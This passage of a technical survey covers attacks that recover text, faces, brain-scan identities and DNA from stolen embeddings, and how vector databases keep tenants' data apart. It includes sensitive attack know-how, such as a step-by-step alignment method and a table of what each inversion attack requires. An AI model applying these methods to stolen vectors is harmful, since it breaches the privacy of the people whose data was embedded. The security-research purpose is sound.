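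Intuitively, similarity comes from meaning, so any good encoder should place a lease near a tenancy agreement and far from a soup recipe. Two encoders can do this with very different vectors. When Jha and colleagues embedded the same texts with GTR and with Granite, an encoder from IBM, the average cosine between the two vectors for each text was −0.03. But if the distances between texts roughly agree, those distances are enough to align the two sets of vectors, just as the pattern of towns is enough to line up two unlabelled maps of one country when one has been rotated.

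To find the alignment, vec2vec trains networks that map vectors from either encoder into a shared space and from there into either encoder's space. Other networks, called discriminators, are trained to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones, while the translator is trained to produce vectors they misclassify as genuine. With only this training, the vector of a lease could become a plausible vector for a recipe. The training therefore also penalizes the translator when a vector translated into the other space and back doesn't return to where it started, or when translation changes how similar two texts' vectors are. When Jha and colleagues removed either of these penalties, matching fell to zero.

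They measured matching as top-1 accuracy, the share of translated embeddings whose closest match among the target encoder's embeddings of 8,192 texts belonged to the same text. For questions and Wikipedia answers like those used in training, top-1 accuracy was between 82% and 100% across 20 combinations of five encoders. Three of the encoders descend from BERT, and their vectors matched at 99–100% without translation, so those combinations were easy. Between unrelated encoders, untranslated vectors matched at 0%, but vec2vec still reached at least 82%.

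The same translators did much worse on hospital records. Between unrelated encoders, top-1 accuracy ranged from 1% to 60%. On tweets it was 53–100%, though with only 800 candidates.

In the matching test, the right answer was already among the candidates. An attacker has no such list, so high matching accuracy does not give them any text. Jha and colleagues therefore tried two ways of extracting information from the translated vectors.

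They first compared each hospital record's translated embedding with the embeddings of 2,673 disease descriptions and took the ten closest. For translations between unrelated encoders, at least one of the ten was correct for 9–36% of records, compared with 76–100% using the right encoder and no translation. All ten guesses would therefore be wrong for most patients, and even a correct diagnosis could appear among as many as nine wrong ones.

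They also ran ZSInvert on translated vectors of 50 Enron emails and 50 tweets. For the best pairs of encoders, 80% of the emails and 67% of the tweets leaked information. The test was lenient, because the language model GPT-4o only judged whether each reconstruction leaked anything about the original. An email to John about trades on a particular date became a phrase about future transactions and "John G". The reconstruction of an expense report awaiting approval mentioned an upcoming expense statement. Other reconstructions included company names, outages and lunch orders. A thief could use these outputs to choose which vectors to work on further, but they are far from readable copies of the emails.

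The attack also needs a large sample. Jha and colleagues normally trained on a million vectors from each encoder. When they used fewer vectors from one of the encoders, top-1 accuracy was 81% with 50,000 and 1% with 10,000. Training took one to seven days on a GPU and often failed. For one pair of unrelated encoders, only 3 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy within the allotted time, compared with 14 of 15 for a related pair. A real attacker would have no matched pairs of vectors to measure accuracy with, and would have to choose between runs using indirect signs such as the training loss.

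Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, removed most of the cost and the instability. He assumed that the translation is close to a rotation, and looked for one with standard methods:

1. Sort each set of vectors into 20 clusters, which should correspond to common themes.
2. Measure how similar the cluster centres are to each other within each space, and pair up the clusters so that the two tables of similarities agree as well as possible. Repeat this 30 times, since clustering is partly random.
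3. Describe every vector by its similarity to the paired centres. These descriptions are comparable across the two spaces, so each vector can be matched with the average of its 50 nearest counterparts.
4. Fit the best rotation to these rough matches, convert the vectors with it, match them again, and refit, many times over.

Top-1 accuracy was 96–100% for the same 20 combinations. Each run took under ten minutes on an ordinary processor. Dar used 60,000 texts in all and set aside 8,192 for testing, which left about 26,000 vectors per encoder. An attacker might use the same method to find the secret matrix in defences that rotate vectors. Dar measured only matching and did not try to recover text.

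Both studies split a single collection of texts between the two encoders, with no text in common. Someone who steals a hospital's vectors would have to find a large body of similar text without knowing exactly what the hospital stored. Neither study tested how much the two sets of text can differ before the alignment fails. All the encoders in the main tests were small public models, so the results do not establish that vec2vec works on commercial ones.

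A shared database makes it easier for an attacker to get enough vectors for vec2vec. A law firm with 5,000 chunks has fewer than vec2vec was shown to work with, but a leaked index of a thousand such firms holds five million vectors from the same encoder. The attacker can learn the translation from all of them and apply it to a single firm's vectors.

### Other languages

Most of these results are for English. Chen and colleagues also trained ALGEN generators for French, German and Spanish. With 1,000 pairs from OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, ROUGE-L was 24 for English, 23 for French and 21 for Spanish, but only 10 for German. The German generator was also weak on vectors from its own encoder, so the low score does not mean that German text is safer. Scores were usually lower when the generator and the stolen text were in different languages, partly because the output was often in the wrong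 language. For example, the English generator produced "a chemical compound composed of carbon" from a French definition of an organic compound containing only carbon. Such output scores almost nothing on word-matching measures, although an attacker who reads English may prefer it to the original. There is little evidence on how well the other attacks work in other languages. Xiao trained on multilingual text, but compared ten languages using translations of one sentence. Zero2Text only writes ASCII tokens, whose letters are all unaccented Latin ones, so it cannot produce Russian or Chinese without modification.

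### What each attack requires

An attacker often has some idea which encoder was used. The length of the vectors narrows the possibilities, and a stolen configuration file or the application's documentation may name the model. The table lists what each attack needs from the victim's encoder, regardless of whether the attacker makes the training pairs or gets them from a leak.

| Attack | Stolen vectors | Text–vector pairs | Encoder queries during the attack | Must the attacker know the encoder? |
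|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text | One | About 5 million | Up to about 3,200 per text | Yes |
| *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* | One | About 8,000 | None | No, if the pairs are leaked |
| ALGEN | One | 30 to 1,000 | None | No, if the pairs are leaked |
| ZSInvert | One | None | Many per text | Yes |
| Zero2Text | One | None in advance | About 2,180 per text | Yes |
| Masked diffusion | One | 2 million | None | Yes, to make the pairs |
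| vec2vec | About 50,000 or more | None | None | No |
| mini-vec2vec (matching only) | About 26,000 in the tests | None | None | No |

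## How much can be recovered from realistic data?

An attacker who steals the embedding of a short sentence has a fair chance of recovering it word for word. Published attacks on passages of several hundred tokens recover the subject but lose most of the wording. Morris and colleagues reported recovering 92% of 32-token passages exactly, which is at the high end of the range.

### Repeating the original experiments

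*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, by four researchers at the University of Amsterdam, tests the Vec2Text models that Morris and colleagues published. It does not train new ones, so it checks how well the attack performs but not how easily someone else could build it.

The researchers reproduced two of the three main results on samples of 1,000 texts. For GTR and 32-token passages, the exact-match rate was 94%, compared with the original 92%. For OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 and passages averaging 81 tokens, it was 8.1%, compared with 8.0%. They could not check the third result, 61% for OpenAI's encoder on passages of up to 32 tokens, because Morris and colleagues never released that model. The 128-token version, which they tried on the short passages instead, recovered only 4.8%. With a single candidate, extra rounds of correction slightly lowered BLEU, from 40.8 after one round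 to 37.9 after fifty.

The researchers conclude that Vec2Text works best near the length of its training texts. They have no clear explanation for the poor result at 32 tokens. Length can't be the whole reason, since the same model reached a BLEU of 95 on Quora questions, which average 16 tokens. Truncation may also matter, because a passage cut at 32 tokens usually stops mid-sentence, which the 128-token model would rarely have seen in training, while a Quora question is a complete text. If so, 4.8% is too low an estimate for complete short texts.

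The table shows how the 128-token model performed on other collections, with up to 50 rounds and eight candidates. The reproduction used 200 texts from each collection.

| Texts | Average tokens | BLEU, Morris and colleagues | BLEU, reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | 16 | 95.5 | 95.1 |
| Tweets (Signal-1M) | 24 | 80.7 | 57.7 |
| Web passages (MS MARCO, the training collection) | 72 | 59.6 | 58.1 |
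| Wikipedia text (Climate-Fever) | 73 | 44.9 | 54.8 |
| Wikipedia text (Natural Questions) | 95 | 32.7 | 14.7 |
| Biomedical abstracts (BioASQ) | 127 | 22.8 | 8.6 |
| News articles (TREC-News) | 128 | 14.5 | 7.9 |

Most of the reproduced scores on unfamiliar text are lower than the originals, some by more than half. Based on logs in Morris and colleagues' code repository, the Amsterdam researchers suspect that the original tests used several versions of the model, some trained for longer, and samples as small as 90 texts. The lower scores may therefore reflect the published model rather than the best one an attacker could train.

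Length and subject matter vary together in this table, so their effects are hard to separate. The web passages and the Climate-Fever texts are almost equally long, and their reproduced scores are close (58 and 55), although the original scores were further apart. The Natural Questions passages also come from Wikipedia but are about 20 tokens longer, and their reproduced score is only 15. This suggests that length matters more than an unfamiliar subject, at least for ordinary prose.

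Passwords are a harder test in one respect, because training an encoder to compare meanings does little to make it preserve the spelling of a string like "huevos1998". The researchers took 1,000 passwords at each of three strengths from a 2015 leak and embedded each one separately. The inversion model for OpenAI's encoder recovered 36% of the easy passwords, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones. The inversion model for GTR recovered none, possibly because it had less training data.

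A password buried in a page of configuration notes would be much harder to recover than one embedded alone. If a password is weak and embedded alone, an attacker who can query the encoder may not need an inversion model. They can embed a list of common passwords and look for a vector that matches the stolen one. The same method works on any short field with few possible values that the application embeds separately, such as a diagnosis code.

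### Newer encoders and five kinds of text

Elaasar and Lopes trained Vec2Text for two newer commercial encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and for GTR as a baseline. They tried to recover 800 texts in each of five categories from their embeddings. All the texts were 60 to 80 characters long, about the length of a search query or a short message, so differences between categories do not simply reflect length.

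The general instructions are requests that people might type into a chatbot. The health-related ones come from the same collection and contain at least one of fifteen keywords, such as "patient" or "vaccine". For the paraphrased category, a language model reworded each general instruction while keeping its meaning. The table gives the percentage of exact matches, and its last column gives ROUGE-L on a scale of 0 to 100.

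| Category | GTR | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small | ROUGE-L, text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8 | 31.6 | 47.4 | 86.1 |
| General instructions | 11.1 | 18.5 | 24.5 | 72.2 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1 | 12.6 | 19.8 | 57.9 |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0 | 9.9 | 14.4 | 54.4 |
| Short code snippets | 6.0 | 7.0 | 9.8 | 34.4 |

These rates come from a much smaller search than the one that produced the original 92%. Elaasar and Lopes allowed at most five corrections and kept one candidate, while the original experiments gained a lot from further rounds of correction and extra candidates. An attacker who searched longer could probably do better than 47.4%.

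The top row is based on prompts rather than patient records, so it is not a finding about medical data. Many health questions follow a template such as "What are the symptoms of ...", which the inversion model can complete from very little information. Elaasar and Lopes did not run the model with the embedding missing or shuffled, so their figures don't show how much of the recovered text came from the embedding and how much the model would have guessed anyway. Exact matches fell for all three encoders when the general instructions were paraphrased in less usual words, which also suggests that some of the recovered text was guessed.

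The clinical notes that Morris and colleagues attacked, about a quarter of which Vec2Text rebuilt exactly, are better evidence about hospital data.

Code was the hardest category to recover. In one example, a Python function that adds two numbers, "def add(a, b): return a + b", became "def add(x, y): return return". The output is not valid code, but it still reveals the function's name and number of arguments. This is only mildly reassuring for services like Cursor that keep embeddings of customers' code, because the test did not cover longer files and the attack was trained on web passages, whereas an attacker interested in code would train on code.

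OpenAI's encoder has the longest vectors of the three and the highest exact-match rate in every category. The encoders also differ in their training, so this doesn't show that longer vectors leak more. GTR, which has the shortest vectors, had a higher BLEU score than mistral-embed on paraphrases (24.4 against 13.8).

The attack needs powerful but not unusual hardware. The 61 hours of training for OpenAI's encoder ran on five RTX 6000 Ada cards, workstation GPUs with 48 GB of memory each. Training took about as long for mistral-embed and about 32 hours for GTR, for a total of about 773 GPU-hours across the three encoders. Attacking 800 texts from OpenAI's encoder then took about 55 minutes on one card, or four seconds per text. At that rate, a million stolen vectors would take one card 48 days, and an attacker could divide the work among several cards.

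Elaasar and Lopes tested one attack, trained it once per encoder and used only English text. They give no confidence intervals. With 800 texts, a rate near 47% has a sampling error of about 3.5 percentage points either way, and a second training run might shift the results further. The large gaps between categories should remain, but the ranking of GTR and mistral-embed on Wikipedia passages could change because the two encoders are less than a point apart.

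### When the score and the harm disagree

An exact-match rate can miss a leak, as it did with the names in the clinical notes. In another illustrative pair from Elaasar and Lopes, the question "What are the early warning signs of type 2 diabetes in adults?" became "What are the symptoms of type 2 diabetes and how is it treated?" The reconstruction preserves the disease, which is the sensitive part, but fails exact match and has a ROUGE-L of only 0.56.

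Scores for similarity can mislead in the opposite direction, because most of the words in a sentence are not the secret. Suppose a hospital has embedded the invented sentence "Maria Keller was admitted to the clinic on Monday with ovarian cancer." Here are two possible reconstructions:

| Reconstruction | Exact match | ROUGE-L | Name and diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovarian cancer: Maria Keller, in clinic since Monday. | No | 0.40 | Both right |
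| Peter Braun was admitted to the clinic on Monday with kidney stones. | No | 0.67 | Both wrong |

The first reconstruction is a serious breach of Maria Keller's privacy. The second reveals little more than an admission on a Monday, but it scores far higher because it copies the sentence's structure. The second could also do a different kind of harm if someone believed it.

Real results show the same conflict between measures. Tragoudaras, Aslanidis and colleagues reran GEIA, which writes a sentence directly from its embedding, and an older attack that only predicts a set of words. Their GEIA scores were mostly within a few points of the originals, but the older attack did better than Li and colleagues had reported. On Wikipedia-based sentences, it scored higher than GEIA on word overlap, with an F1 of 35–39% against 32–36%. But it recovered only 2–3% of the named entities, while GEIA recovered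 12–17%, so ranking the attacks by word overlap would put the less dangerous one first.

GEIA recovered more named entities from chat messages than from Wikipedia-based text, 26–51% depending on the encoder. The chat sentences are shorter, about 12 words on average against 18, and the collection contains far fewer different named entities, 1,425 against 46,567. Most of the chat names probably appeared in the training data of the attacker's model, which makes them easier for it to produce. The names in a customer's own files may be closer to the Wikipedia case, unless the attacker can get a list of likely names.

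Tragoudaras and colleagues also tested whether an embedding can reveal something about the encoder's training data. They took Wikipedia sentences on which the encoders had been trained, replaced the names with placeholders and embedded the result. They then compared the probabilities that GEIA's language model assigned to the original names and to plausible substitutes. The model assigned clearly higher probabilities to the original names when it was given the embedding, but there was almost no difference without it.

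They take this as a sign that the encoders remember names from training. But the experiment did not make the model produce the missing names, and the preference might arise partly because the original names fit the rest of the sentence better than the substitutes. Whether encoders remember names would matter in a shared database if the operator had trained the encoder further on its tenants' documents.

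### Passages of several hundred tokens

Many chunks in real databases are longer than anything in these tests. The 2026 result closest to those lengths is *ctELM* (Ondov, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which used clinical trial abstracts averaging 304 tokens. *ctELM* connected an open encoder, bge-large-en-v1.5, to the language model Llama-3.1-8B through a small network that converts an embedding into a form the language model can process like a word. After training on about 190,000 abstracts, the system could write an abstract from an embedding alone.

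Ondov and colleagues scored the output by the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of the original. Their best versions reached 0.87. Vec2Text scored 0.70 on the same task and 0.77 after further training on trial abstracts. It reached 0.82 when the researchers gave it a separate embedding for each section of an abstract, which is an easier problem.

A cosine of 0.87 indicates the right kind of trial, but it does not measure how many of the drugs, doses and results are correct. For a rough comparison, Vec2Text's uncorrected first guesses on 32-token passages averaged a cosine of 0.91 in the Amsterdam reproduction, with a different encoder, and none matched the original exactly.

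Fluent output is poor evidence of recovery, as another experiment by Ondov and colleagues shows. They averaged the embeddings of two randomly chosen abstracts, which gives a vector that doesn't correspond to any real text, and had the system write an abstract from it. Two members of the team with medical degrees then saw 50 of these invented abstracts in total, each next to a real one, and had to pick out the real one. They chose the invented abstract 44% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. An attacker who decodes a damaged or badly translated vector may therefore get a convincing document that nobody wrote.

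*Rep2Text* reports how much wording was recovered at similar lengths, though from a language model's internal vector at the last token rather than a search embedding. With Llama-3.2-3B, single-word overlap between the reconstruction and the original fell from 0.46 at 16 tokens to 0.30 at 128 tokens, and was also 0.30 at 256. Recovery of names and longer word sequences kept falling, while the score for topic was still 0.68 at 256 tokens. Badger's experiment on 512-token texts also suggests that little exact wording can be recovered.

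No published attack appears to have rebuilt passages of several hundred tokens word for word from ordinary search embeddings. There also seems to be no test of how often an attacker can recover a name that occurs once in a full-page chunk, which is what a law firm or a hospital would most want to know. So far, the measured risk is greatest for applications that embed short texts separately, such as search queries, chat messages or one-sentence notes about a user. With page-length chunks, an attacker can expect to learn which customer has documents about a merger or an illness, but any figures or dates in the reconstruction are unreliable.

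### Faces, brain scans and DNA

Vector databases also hold embeddings of images and biological data, some of which reveal more than text embeddings do. In *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors*, Prabhakar, Xu and Saxena (2025) attacked FaceNet, a face recognition encoder. They trained an image generator on photographs of 9,177 people and used it to rebuild faces from the embeddings of other people, 1,000 from each of three collections. FaceNet accepted 99.9–100% of the rebuilt images as the person in the original photograph. It accepted a randomly chosen photograph of someone else 0.9–1.5% of the time.

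Two real photographs of the same person passed only 77–95% of the time. The rebuilt faces matched better than real ones because the generator targets the same vector used for the comparison. The test measures whether an image can fool FaceNet. That is enough to threaten a face login, but it doesn't show whether an acquaintance would recognise the person.

An attacker can identify a patient from the embedding of a brain scan without reconstructing the scan. Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI*, assumed that the attacker has another scan of the same patient, perhaps from a different clinic, and looks for the embedding closest to that scan's. With the most revealing of five encoders, the closest match belonged to the right person for up to 99% of scans in a collection of 69 people and for more than 90% in a collection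 of 150. None of the encoders had been trained to identify anyone. A simple classifier also predicted the patient's recorded sex with a balanced accuracy of up to 95.5% in the smaller collection and 91% in the larger one, where guessing would give 50%. Finding one patient among a hospital's hundreds of thousands would be harder.

*How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* (Kreuer, Ouaari and Pfeifer, 2026) measured the share of a DNA sequence that an attacker gets right, counting every wrong, missing or extra letter as an error. For the encoder Evo 2, the share was almost 100% at 15 letters and 67% at 100. Nucleotide Transformer v2 fell from 98% at 10 letters to 68% at 100, and DNABERT-2 stayed between 51% and 56%. Random guesses scored 34–44%.

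Even the poor reconstructions could identify people, because small clues add up over many places in the genome. Kreuer and colleagues reconstructed 25-letter stretches from places where human genomes commonly differ, and compared them with the known genomes of 1,000 candidates. If the attacker knew where each stretch came from, 32 stretches were enough to pick the right person 99% of the time with Evo 2 or Nucleotide Transformer v2, but the attacker needed 256 with DNABERT-2. Without the positions, the attacker needed 64 stretches for Evo 2 and 128 for Nucleotide Transformer v2, and the attack on DNABERT-2 failed.

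An attacker may care more about what an ordinary picture shows than about its exact pixels. *Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings* (2026) describes a method that recovers tags and written descriptions from image embeddings, including those of commercial encoders from Google and Cohere, without rebuilding the image.

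## How do vector databases keep tenants apart?

An attacker must obtain someone else's vectors before inverting them, and the layout of the database largely determines how many tenants' vectors one mistake exposes. An operator can give each tenant a separate cluster, a separate collection, or a partition inside a collection, or can record each vector's tenant in a metadata field that every search has to check. The cheaper layouts depend more on the application making every request correctly.

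### Four layouts

A cluster is a group of servers running one installation of the database. If each tenant has its own cluster, the network and the operating system keep tenants apart, and no query sent to tenant A's cluster can return tenant B's records. In its managed cloud, Qdrant runs every cluster in locked-down containers, blocks access from other customers, and gives paid clusters dedicated resources. Customers can also run the software on their own infrastructure, in either a hybrid or a private version. Qdrant receives configuration details and telemetry from the hybrid version but has no access to the stored records, and the private version has no connection to Qdrant.

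This separates Qdrant's customers from each other. A software company that serves 500 law firms from one cluster still has to separate the firms itself, and giving each firm its own cluster would be wasteful. A firm with 5,000 chunks and vectors of 1,536 numbers needs only about 31 MB for the vectors, but its cluster would need its own memory, upgrades, backups and monitoring. With separate clusters, though, a stolen key to one cluster would expose only one firm. Exposing all of them would take a fault in something the clusters share, such as the control plane, which the operator uses to create and administer customers' databases.

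The firms could instead share a cluster and each have their own collection. A Qdrant collection has its own records and its own search graph, so A's graph contains no links to B's vectors. The collection name in each request determines which firm's documents it searches, so a bug that fills in the wrong name lets A's lawyer search all of B's documents. A stolen key that is valid for the whole cluster gives access to every collection.

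This layout uses disk space inefficiently when tenants are small. When Tian and colleagues gave each RedNote user a collection, the collections of users with at most ten memories took up 8,327 times as much disk space as the data in them. For users with more than 500 memories, the factor was 12. Extrapolating from their measurements, they estimate that separate collections for 40 million users would need 7.4 billion files, compared with 567,000 for a shared collection. Qdrant limits each cluster in its cloud to 1,000 collections by default. Its *Configure Multitenancy* recommends separate collections only for a limited number of tenants that need strict isolation.

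Partitions inside a collection or index cost less. In Pinecone, the usual layout is one namespace per tenant, and each search or write goes to a single namespace. According to Pinecone's *Working with namespaces*, no operation searches all namespaces at once. If a developer forgets to name one, the request goes to a default namespace. As long as that namespace is empty, the search returns nothing and exposes no tenant's data. If the code that stores records has the same bug, every tenant's records end up in the default namespace, and searches that omit the name will find them.

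Weaviate can create tenants automatically when an application first uses their names. Its documentation warns that "TenantOne", "tenantOne" and "TenntOne" become three different tenants. Such a typo hides some of a customer's documents from the customer without showing them to anyone else. An operator who later deletes "TenantOne" could also leave the misspelled tenant's records behind.

Tenants often differ greatly in size, so Qdrant can mix layouts. Small tenants share a shard, which is a part of the collection with its own storage, and each large tenant gets its own. Qdrant announced in 2025 that operators can move a growing tenant to its own shard without downtime or changes to the application.

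A partition can hold several tenants. Milvus, another vector database, uses each tenant's identifier to compute which of a fixed number of partitions the tenant belongs to. With 8,000 tenants and 16 partitions, about 500 tenants would share each one. Searching a single partition narrows the search, but the query still has to filter by tenant identifier to exclude the other tenants in that partition.

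In the last layout, all tenants share one index and only a metadata filter separates them. The filter adds little to each record, and the operator can create a tenant or change someone's access by editing a field. *Accurate and Efficient Metadata Filtering in Pinecone's Serverless Vector Database* (Ingber and Liberty, 2025) describes a system in which metadata can change independently of the vector index, so the database has to apply the filter accurately at query time.

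Filtering by metadata can expose every tenant's data if a search omits the filter. Agno's *Per-User Isolation*, a code example from a framework for building AI agents, stores each chunk's owner in Pinecone's metadata. A search as Alice returns her chunks and shared content. A search with an empty user ID returns everyone's chunks, because the example treats it as an administrator's search. A document uploaded without an owner is visible to all users. If a bug in the login code leaves the user ID empty, an ordinary user gets the administrator's view. By contrast, when each tenant has a namespace and the default one is unused, a search that omits the namespace returns nothing.

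PostgreSQL, a general-purpose database, can apply the tenant filter itself. Its pgvector extension adds vector search, and its row-level security feature lets an administrator attach an access rule to a table, which PostgreSQL then applies to every query on that table. *Honeybee* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the rule looks up the user's roles and returns only the rows those roles may read. A developer can then no longer expose other tenants' data by forgetting a filter. However, the application can still give PostgreSQL the wrong user or log in with an account that is exempt from the rules, such as a superuser or, by default, the table's owner.

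Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, recommend PostgreSQL partly because they think it prevents developers from forgetting an application filter. But their sample query selects the tenant with an ordinary WHERE condition, which a developer can forget as easily as a metadata filter. The protection they describe requires a row-level security rule. Their speed test is more useful. On 50,000 documents, a search limited by tenant and category took 0.46 milliseconds as a single query, compared with 1.77 milliseconds when the application combined results from two tables.

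The table shows which of these mechanisms separate the stored data and which only add a condition to the query.

| Mechanism | Separate storage? | What selects the tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Qdrant cluster | Yes | The cluster's address and key |
| Qdrant collection | Yes, on shared servers | The collection's name in the request |
| Pinecone namespace | Yes, according to Pinecone | The namespace's name in the request |
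| Qdrant dedicated shard | Yes, inside one collection | The shard that receives the request |
| Milvus partition key | Only from tenants in other partitions | A condition on the tenant's identifier |
| Qdrant payload filter | No, though Qdrant can place a tenant's records near each other | A condition in the query |
| PostgreSQL row-level security | No | A condition that PostgreSQL adds to the query |

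### Filtering before, during or after the search

A correct filter keeps other tenants' records out of the results whether the database applies it before, during or after the nearest-neighbour search. The timing affects speed and recall, which is the share of the true nearest permitted vectors that the search finds.

Suppose tenant A owns 1,000 of the 1,000,000 vectors in a shared index, and they are spread evenly among the others. A's share s is 0.001. If the database searches first and filters afterwards, the ten nearest vectors include 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 of A's on average, so about 99 searches in 100 return nothing. To have k = 10 results left, the search must fetch about

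k / s = 10 / 0.001 = 10,000

candidates. Even that gives ten results only on average. The number varies from search to search, and about 46% of searches would end up with fewer than ten. Getting at least ten in 95% of searches takes about 15,700 candidates.

Software may not allow lists that long. Zhong and colleagues give 1,000 as a typical upper limit in databases like pgvector, and a list of 1,000 candidates would include one of A's vectors on average. The lawyer would see one contract or none, and a language model would base its answer on that result. The search would miss documents that the firm has, although the database would leak nothing.

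Filtering before the search avoids this. The database looks up A's vectors in an ordinary index on the tenant field and compares the query with each of them. For A, this takes 1,000 comparisons and misses nothing. But the time grows with the number of matching vectors, and *Curator* (Jin, Maggs and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a narrow filter can match tens of thousands of vectors in a large collection.

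A database can also check permissions for each vector as the search reaches it, and stop once it has enough permitted results. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in another paper called *Curator*, consider this the best known way to filter a shared index and report that major vector databases use it. This method works poorly for small tenants on a graph index such as HNSW. If the search skips other tenants' vectors, it loses the links that lead through them and may never reach some of tenant A's. If it follows those links, it spends most of its time on vectors it cannot return.

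Extra links would keep A's vectors connected, but each vector would need too many. To have m links to vectors of the same tenant, a vector needs about m / s links in total. With m = 16 and s = 0.001, that is 16,000 links per vector. Qdrant therefore chooses a search method for each segment by estimating how many of its vectors match the filter. If there are few, it compares the query with all of them. Otherwise, it searches the graph and filters along the way.

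### Why tenants' vectors are not spread evenly

A tenant's documents tend to be about its business, so their vectors lie close together. When Jin, Wu and colleagues plotted the embeddings of scientific abstracts, the papers that one tenant could read formed a distinct cluster. If A's lawyers mostly ask about matters in their own files, A's vectors are more common near their queries than in the index as a whole, so the search needs fewer than 10,000 candidates.

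Filtering a shared index after the search lowers recall when a query is about something outside the tenant's own data, because the nearest vectors then belong to other tenants. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra, 2026) tested queries from outside the data a user was allowed to read. Recall fell to 0.90–0.93 with this approach, while the paper's own method stayed at 0.99 or higher.

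The clustering that Jin, Wu and colleagues found comes partly from their test data. They had no real access lists, so they made each tenant from a photo tag or a category of scientific papers, which groups similar items by definition. Real tenants in the same line of business would overlap much more. If 500 law firms store similar leases, tenant A's leases may be only one in 500 of those near the query, and the search still has to fetch about 5,000 candidates to keep ten of A's.

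Tenants also differ in size. At RedNote, 90% of users have 34 or fewer memories, while the largest 7.5% of users hold 41.5% of all memories. A fixed number of candidates that works for a large tenant would return no results for a small one.

### One shared tree, with a smaller tree for each tenant

Jin, Wu and colleagues compared giving each tenant a separate index with filtering a shared one. On a million photographs, separate indexes were on average 37.2 times as fast but took 10.1 times as much memory. Much of that memory held duplicate photographs, because an average of 13 tenants had access to each photograph and each tenant's index stored its own copy. Law firms with no documents in common would not need these copies, so separate indexes would mainly add the fixed overhead of each collection.

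The Curator design stores each vector once. It groups all the vectors into clusters of neighbours and repeatedly divides those clusters, forming a tree. Each tenant has a smaller tree that follows some of the same branches. Tenant A's tree continues down to small clusters where A has many vectors, but stops early and keeps a short list where A has few. At each branch, a compact membership test called a Bloom filter indicates whether A has any vectors further down. The test sometimes gives a false positive, but this only wastes time because the search takes its results from A's own lists.

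Curator was 7.7 times as fast as a filtered HNSW index on the photographs and 40.3 times as fast on two million abstracts, with little extra memory. Compared with separate HNSW indexes, it used about an eighth of the memory but took 3.3 to 4.7 times as long per query. In a test where one tenant's data stayed the same size while other tenants' data grew, Curator's speed stayed roughly constant, but the filtered indexes slowed down.

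The 2026 version of Curator works alongside an ordinary graph index, which handles filters that match many vectors. Curator handles filters that match few, and for these Jin, Maggs and colleagues measured searches up to 20.9 times as fast as comparing the query with every matching vector. Adding Curator increased memory use by 4.3% and construction time by 5.5%.

### Partitions by role

Tenants inside one company, such as departments, often share documents, and their permissions usually follow roles such as HR or finance. HoneyBee, a system by Zhong and colleagues, uses these roles to decide which documents to copy. It starts with one index of all documents, then repeatedly takes the largest index and moves roles out of it into a new one. It chooses the role that saves the most search time per extra document stored, and stops when the memory budget runs out. If roles in both indexes may read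 a document, both indexes get a copy.

Zhong and colleagues tested HoneyBee on a million Wikipedia paragraphs with 1,000 simulated users and 100 roles. When permissions followed an organisation chart and searches returned ten results, HoneyBee was six times as fast as row-level security and used 1.4 times the memory, compared with 3.5 times for a separate index for every role. In the best case, with 100 results per search, HoneyBee was 13.5 times as fast as row-level security and used 1.24 times the memory. With random permissions, it was only 1.3 times as fast and used 1.9 times the memory, because there were no natural groups of documents to separate.

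HoneyBee uses partitions to make searches faster, but its indexes can contain documents that a user must not see, so security still depends on filtering the results of each search.

Han and colleagues measure how mixed an index is with an inflation factor λ, calculated for each role:

λ = (vectors in the index) / (vectors in the index that the role may read)

They round λ up to a whole number. A search has to keep about λ times as many candidates to make up for those the filter removes. When a role may read everything in an index, λ is 1. For tenant A in the shared index, λ is 1,000,000 / 1,000 = 1,000.

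They also estimate search time, as

a log₂ n + b e + c

where n is the size of the index and e is the number of candidates kept. On their machine, a was 0.0821, b was 0.1159 and c was 2.311. With 100 candidates, a separate index of A's 1,000 vectors gives about 14.7. The shared index needs 100,000 candidates and gives about 11,600, nearly 800 times as much. The size of the index itself adds less than 1 to the estimate, so almost all of the cost comes from the extra candidates. This calculation again assumes that A's vectors are spread evenly.

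The VEDA method first sorts documents into blocks, one for each combination of roles that may read them. It can then copy a block into a group whose roles may all read it, which uses more storage but adds no documents that those roles must not see. It can also merge two blocks, which uses no extra storage but raises λ for some roles. VEDA chooses the steps that save the most search time for the storage they use. When a query arrives, VEDA first searches the groups that contain only permitted documents, and searches a mixed group more deeply only if that group might hold a closer match.

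Across three datasets, VEDA was on average 8.7 to 42.6 times as fast as HoneyBee and 2.2 to 5.6 times as fast as SIEVE, which builds separate indexes for frequently used filters. All three systems were limited by default to 10% extra storage, a tight limit for HoneyBee, whose own best results came with 24–40% more memory. The access rules came from a benchmark of organisational permissions, so the gains could differ in a real company. Partitions also stop helping when a user can read nearly everything, so Han and colleagues use a shared index with a filter for users with access to more than 80% of the data.

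### Hundreds of millions of tiny tenants

RedNote's users have about nine memories each on average, far too few to justify an index per user. A shared Qdrant collection also worked poorly, even with Qdrant's recommended settings for many tenants. Tian and colleagues ran the same queries for the same users while the collection grew from 400,000 to 400 million users. The data read from disk per query rose from 566 KiB to 14.0 MiB, although those users' own memories had not changed.

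RedMem-Store gives each user a "virtual collection". A directory in memory holds 32 bytes per user and gives the location of each user's small map on disk. The map lists the blocks that contain the user's vectors and texts. To answer a query, the system reads those blocks and compares the query with every vector in them. Only users with more than 5,000 memories get an index.

With 400 million users, 99% of queries for users whose data was not already in memory took at most 1.12 milliseconds. Each query read about 140 KiB, regardless of the number of users. The system needed 14 GiB of memory, compared with 153.5 GiB for Qdrant. RedNote cut the hardware cost of its memory service by more than 90% compared with its previous system, which kept every vector in memory.

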